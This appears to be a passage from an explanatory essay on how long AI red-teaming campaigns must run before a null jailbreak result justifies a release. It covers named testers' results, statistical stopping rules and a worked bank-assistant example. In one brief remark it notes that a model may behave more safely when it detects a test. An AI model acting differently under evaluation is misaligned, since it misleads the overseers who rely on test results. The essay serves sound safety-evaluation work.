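The fixes alone could explain the difference, since even the Institute's own jailbreaks might have failed by mid-July. The choice of attacks may matter more. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's responses because these cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working.

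*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the test, estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak "in this way", if one exists. The estimate covers random searches with FAR.AI's tools, so someone with a better method might spend far less. FAR.AI itself warns that the result is not a certificate of safety.

The strict definition of success also made a null result more likely. FAR.AI's grader missed some real jailbreaks, so if the misses were spread evenly, a combination would need a true success rate of about 85% in cybersecurity to reach the 75% threshold. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it if fewer than four succeeded.

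FAR.AI's procedure can find universal jailbreaks, since it produced hundreds on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it found none in Claude Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's automated attacker had got that model to complete 57% of its short cyber tasks. Anthropic's attacker could adapt to each task, while FAR.AI required one fixed combination to work on most requests. A model can therefore pass a test like FAR.AI's and be quite easy for a patient attacker to misuse.

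### A null result that has lasted, with new wording

Of the null results described here, Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 has survived the most public testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the company has no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or another recent model, Opus 5. Fable 5 had been released twelve weeks earlier and had been available for about nine of those weeks. Public release is a harder test than a bounty because anyone could attack the model with any tools they had. However, Anthropic can report only the jailbreaks that it detects or that people tell it about.

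The wording had also changed, from no *universal* jailbreak in June to no "critical" one in September. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that a trusted tester took months to find and kept confidential would score zero for discoverability. It might then fall short of "critical", although Anthropic can raise a score at its discretion. The September statement could therefore be true even if the June one had become false. Nothing in the system card suggests that this happened, but a reader can't treat the two statements as one continuous null result.

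The definition of a failure had also changed. Fable 5.1 allows any user to search source code for vulnerabilities, so behaviour like what Amazon found might now be permitted.

Outside testers of Fable 5.1 again found no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic concluded that all of them relied on requests its policy allows. Four ended with a working exploit, and in each case a less capable model supplied the critical steps. The 74 hours were null by Anthropic's definition, but a team that counted every working exploit would have recorded four successes.

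Two other companies found even less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both of them dual-use.

This group did not include the testers who had made the most worrying progress against Fable 5. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards) before its release. The new null result may reflect stronger safeguards, but the group of testers also changed.

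## Setting the rule in advance and wording the claim

Before the first session, a team can write down its stopping rule and the sentence it hopes to publish, to avoid a change of wording like the one in Anthropic's claims about Fable 5. A team that picks its rule afterwards can choose one its results already satisfy. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the failure rates the test should detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria in advance.

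### Official guidance gives no run length

Official guidance on this decision doesn't specify how many null sessions are enough. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: stating what the safeguards must prevent, listing the safeguards, gathering evidence that they work, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The published summary doesn't define "sufficient". AISI's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes choosing the right measures, and the thresholds that would justify a release, as a key remaining challenge.

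*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to establish that safeguards work before relying on them, and to modify or delay a release if they can't manage the remaining risk. It also advises them to consider leaving a margin of safety, and a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain. The main text gives no number of sessions and no rule for ending a campaign. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since drafted best practices for automated benchmarks (NIST, 2026), and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating uplift, the extra help that AI gives to someone attempting a task. Neither draft is about how long a red-team campaign should last.

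The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test. In its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods and should keep assessing whether their safeguards work. They also commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless they can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. None of these commitments specifies an amount of red-teaming.

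Anthropic's list of cyber activities and its draft severity scale also don't specify how long to search. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. A team therefore has to set its own stopping rule and defend it.

### The steps in order

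1. Name the harm and the threat. The team should say what counts as a failure, who might cause it, and how much time, money and access they would have. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for instance, consider a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The definition must also make sense. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of a perfectly precise but useless one, under which any response containing the word "hibiscus" is undesirable.

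2. Fix the unit of testing and the list of failure categories. Otherwise the team can lengthen its null run by shortening its sessions or merging categories.

3. State the rarest failure that the campaign must find, as a chance per session. No finite campaign can rule out every failure, so this number marks where the claim ends. It should come from the harm, and if the budget can't cover it, the team should say so before testing.

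4. Derive the run length. About 3 divided by the chance per session keeps the risk of missing the failure by bad luck below 5%, if the sessions are independent. Correlated sessions need a longer run. The team should also limit how often it may fix the model and start again, because each new version gets another chance to pass by luck.

5. Require the full run from at least two tester pools, since more sessions with one pool can't reveal its blind spots. NIST recommends choosing red-teamers for their ability, independence and diversity of perspective, and making sure that they have no incentive to fail. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying them well for each success and giving them no shares in the company.

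6. Test a positive control, a system with known flaws, using the same procedure. If the testers can't find those flaws, their null run on the real system means little.

7. Estimate what remains. If the team found failures, it can use the number of categories that appeared only once or twice. If it found none, it can calculate an upper bound. A high estimate is a reason to continue even if the run is long enough.

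8. List what will reopen testing, including a new version of the model, a new family of attacks and a new kind of tester. Changes may also come from outside the company. As Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out, a product built on another company's model can pass its tests and later get worse because that company updates the model, although nobody has changed the product's own code.

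### Would these testers have found it?

Kaur uses two rates to describe how much a null result is worth. The first, *q*₁, is the chance that the procedure finds harm in an unsafe model. The second, *q*₀, is the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. After *n* independent null campaigns, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose an unsafe model would produce a null campaign 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time. One null campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds.

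| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Null campaigns | Odds divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 81 | 6.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 | 0 |

The procedure in the last row breaks nine out of ten unsafe models and nine out of ten acceptable ones. That could happen if its grader flags harmless answers, or if it counts minor lapses that occur in nearly every model. A null result from such a procedure doesn't help the team tell whether the model is unsafe or acceptable. An attack success rate on unsafe models can't reveal this problem because it leaves out *q*₀.

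A positive control lets the team measure *q*₁. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability but almost never report how often their procedure draws it out. FAR.AI's success against Grok 4.5 was close to a control for its null result on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't show that the same attacks would work on a better-defended model.

A control with known flaws probably makes the procedure look better than it is, because somebody has already managed to find each of those flaws. The team can reduce this bias by using flaws that customers or outside researchers reported rather than ones its own testers discovered. It also shouldn't tell the testers which system is the control, since people search harder when they know there is something to find.

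Even with a good control, the measured *q*₁ will be too high if the target model behaves more safely when it detects a test. It is also hard to measure *q*₀, because the team would need a model it already knew to be acceptable. Kaur recommends using an upper bound for *q*₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

### How much evidence the decision needs

The evidence required depends on what each mistake would cost. Kaur defines the loss ratio as the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Release makes sense when the chance that the model is unsafe, multiplied by the first cost, is no greater than the chance that it is acceptable, multiplied by the second. In other words, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 divided by the loss ratio. A null result multiplies the prior odds, those the team held before testing, so this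 multiplier must be no higher than

threshold = 1/(loss ratio × prior odds).

If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the threshold is 1/10. One null campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 divides the odds by nine, which falls just short, and two divide them by 81, which is more than enough. If a missed failure is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/100 and the team needs three campaigns. If the team also thinks the model is four times as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, the threshold falls to 1/400. Three campaigns still meet it, since they divide the odds by 729.

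The formula is only as reliable as its two inputs. A developer may choose a lower loss ratio than an outsider would, but publishing the ratio lets others object. Anthropic's draft severity scale could help developers choose the ratio. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so a team that moves a possible failure up one level should raise its loss ratio by a similar factor.

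The prior odds must refer to the harm named in the first step. A model almost certainly has some vulnerability, but it may be much less likely to have one that would let a novice cause a particular disaster.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the bank from the earlier example wants its chat assistant to answer questions about customers' accounts. The harm is that the assistant reveals one customer's account data to someone else. The threat is a fraudster who knows the customer's name and date of birth, writes in English and will spend a day trying.

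The team defines a session as one day of work by one tester, and puts two leaks in different categories if they need different fixes. It wants to find any leak that at least one session in 20 would reveal. If sessions were independent, that would take 59 consecutive nulls. The team expects a correlation of about 0.1 between results from the same tester, so it plans 72 sessions, with 12 testers working six days each. This leaves about a 5% chance of missing such a leak by bad luck. Security testers and the bank's fraud investigators must each complete the full run, because only one group may be able to find a particular leak. The plan allows two restarts.

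For the positive control, the team builds a copy of the assistant with 20 known leaks, all reported by customers or outside researchers. Other testers from the same two pools run all 144 sessions on the copy, without knowing it is a control. They find all 20 leaks. If these leaks are typical, the procedure misses at most 14% of leaks, with 95% confidence, so *q*₁ is at least 0.86. The team can't measure *q*₀. It assumes that at most one campaign in ten would report a leak in an acceptable assistant, because reviewers will try to reproduce every reported leak.

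An unnecessary delay would cost $500,000. A leak would cost $10 million in a full release to all customers and $2.5 million in a small pilot. Dividing the cost of delay by the cost of a leak gives a threshold of 1/20 for the full release and 1/5 for the pilot. Two of the bank's last four assistants still had a leak after testing and repairs, so the team starts from even odds that this one does too.

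In the first round, the testers find three leaks. After the developer fixes them and the testers check the repairs, both runs start again on the second version. This time all 144 sessions are null. A flawed assistant would produce this result at most 14% of the time and an acceptable one at least 90% of the time, so the odds of a remaining leak fall by a factor of about 6.5. The bank can run the pilot but can't yet release the assistant to everyone.

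The expected costs also favor the pilot. With about a 13% chance of a remaining leak, the expected cost is about $330,000 for the pilot, $430,000 for waiting, and $1.3 million for a full release. More null sessions alone wouldn't change this, because a control with only 20 leaks can't show that the procedure misses fewer than 14% of leaks. To justify a full release with the same prior odds and costs, the team would need to find every leak in a control with about 66 known leaks.

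The team then estimates, from the 144 null sessions and allowing for the correlation, that the chance of a further session finding a leak is below 2.6% at 95% confidence. If the chance were actually 2.6%, 100 fraudsters who each spent a day trying would still have a 93% chance of at least one success. The bank therefore limits the number of accounts in the pilot and watches them for signs of fraud. It will reopen testing if it updates the assistant, adds a language, learns of a new kind of attack or gains access to a new kind of tester, such as an automated attacker.

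It may publish this sentence:

> Twenty-four security testers and fraud investigators tested version 2 in English over 144 one-day sessions and found no way to obtain another customer's account data. In a control test, the same procedure found all 20 known leaks.

### Four ways to report the result

The bank could have described the same campaign in other ways.

| Wording | What it claims | What the team needs to support it |
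|---|---|---|
| "The campaign is exhausted" | Further sessions would find no new failure category | Proof that nothing remains, including in the testers' blind spots |
| "No new category in 144 sessions by these testers" | What happened during testing | An accurate log, with the unit and category list fixed |
| "Rate below 2.6% at 95% confidence" | What further sessions of the same kind would find | Independent sessions, or a correction for correlation |
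| "Budget spent" | Why testing ended | A record of the budget |

"Exhausted" is the only one of these wordings that a single later discovery could prove false. The second stays true whatever happens next, but readers may take it to mean more than it does, so the team should describe the testers and the sessions. *CART* (2026), a paper on an automated red-teaming method, sets a good example by stating that its results describe what the tested attack policies discovered and "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

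The third wording is more useful for a decision, though people can misread it too. The 2.6% is an upper bound for sessions like the bank's and does not directly measure how often customers will encounter a leak. "Budget spent" gives the least information about the model, but it is the honest wording for a team that stopped because the money ran out, even if its last few sessions happened to be null.

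For fixed sets of prompts, Kaur's "claims ladder" shows how many clean, independent prompts each claim requires. The claims about odds compare an unsafe model, with the harm rate at the top of the column, to an acceptable model with half that rate.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a calculated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number |
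| The odds that the model is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A developer with 520 clean prompts may claim a tenfold fall in the odds if the rate that matters is one in 100. If that rate is one in 10,000, the developer may claim only that the harm rate is below about one in 174. For still rarer harms, Kaur recommends saying plainly that no feasible number of clean results can certify the model, and naming the other evidence the developer relies on.

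Kaur also provides a reporting template with 22 entries for each harm category. They include the procedure, the unit of testing, the number of trials and failures, the correlation between results, the upper bound with and without a correction for that correlation, both rates, the threshold with its loss ratio and prior odds, and the strongest claim that the results support. Another entry compares the test prompts with real use, and another records how well attacks from families left out of the main test succeeded. Kaur argues that completing the template mostly means reporting what laboratories already know. That seems optimistic for *q*₀, which Kaur describes as difficult to estimate, but most of the other entries should be easy to supply.

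### Whether to declare exhaustion at all

Red-teamers have good reason never to call a campaign exhausted. OpenAI thinks any model likely has some universal jailbreaks, and UK AISI expects new ways of evading safeguards to emerge after release. If "unsafe" means having at least one jailbreak, the prior odds that a model is unsafe are so high that no feasible run of consecutive nulls could meet the threshold.

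A developer has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Waiting until nothing remains to be found would mean holding it back indefinitely, which also has drawbacks. If no test result could justify a release, developers would have less reason to test carefully and would probably decide based on the schedule. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports a related worry, that some red-teaming is already more of a performance than a way of reducing risk.

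Clymer and colleagues show how a developer can decide whether to release a model without claiming that red-teamers have found every jailbreak. Their example is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer first sets a limit on the expected harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. A statistical model combines these times with estimates of how many people might attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how much the AI would help them. The developer releases the AI only if the resulting estimate of expected harm is below the limit. A jailbreak doesn't automatically block the release if finding it takes more effort than most attackers would make.

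After release, red-teamers keep testing and look for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because each attempt at serious harm takes a long time. One month was therefore fast enough in that example.

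This is a better basis for a release than a claim of exhaustion, because the plan already accounts for new jailbreaks. However, Clymer and colleagues call their statistical model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, many of which come from expert judgement. The plan also depends on having time to respond. If an attacker could do serious damage with a few answers in one afternoon, a one-month deadline would be useless, and the paper doesn't solve such cases. For those harms, a developer that can't meet its threshold before release should restrict access or hold the model back.
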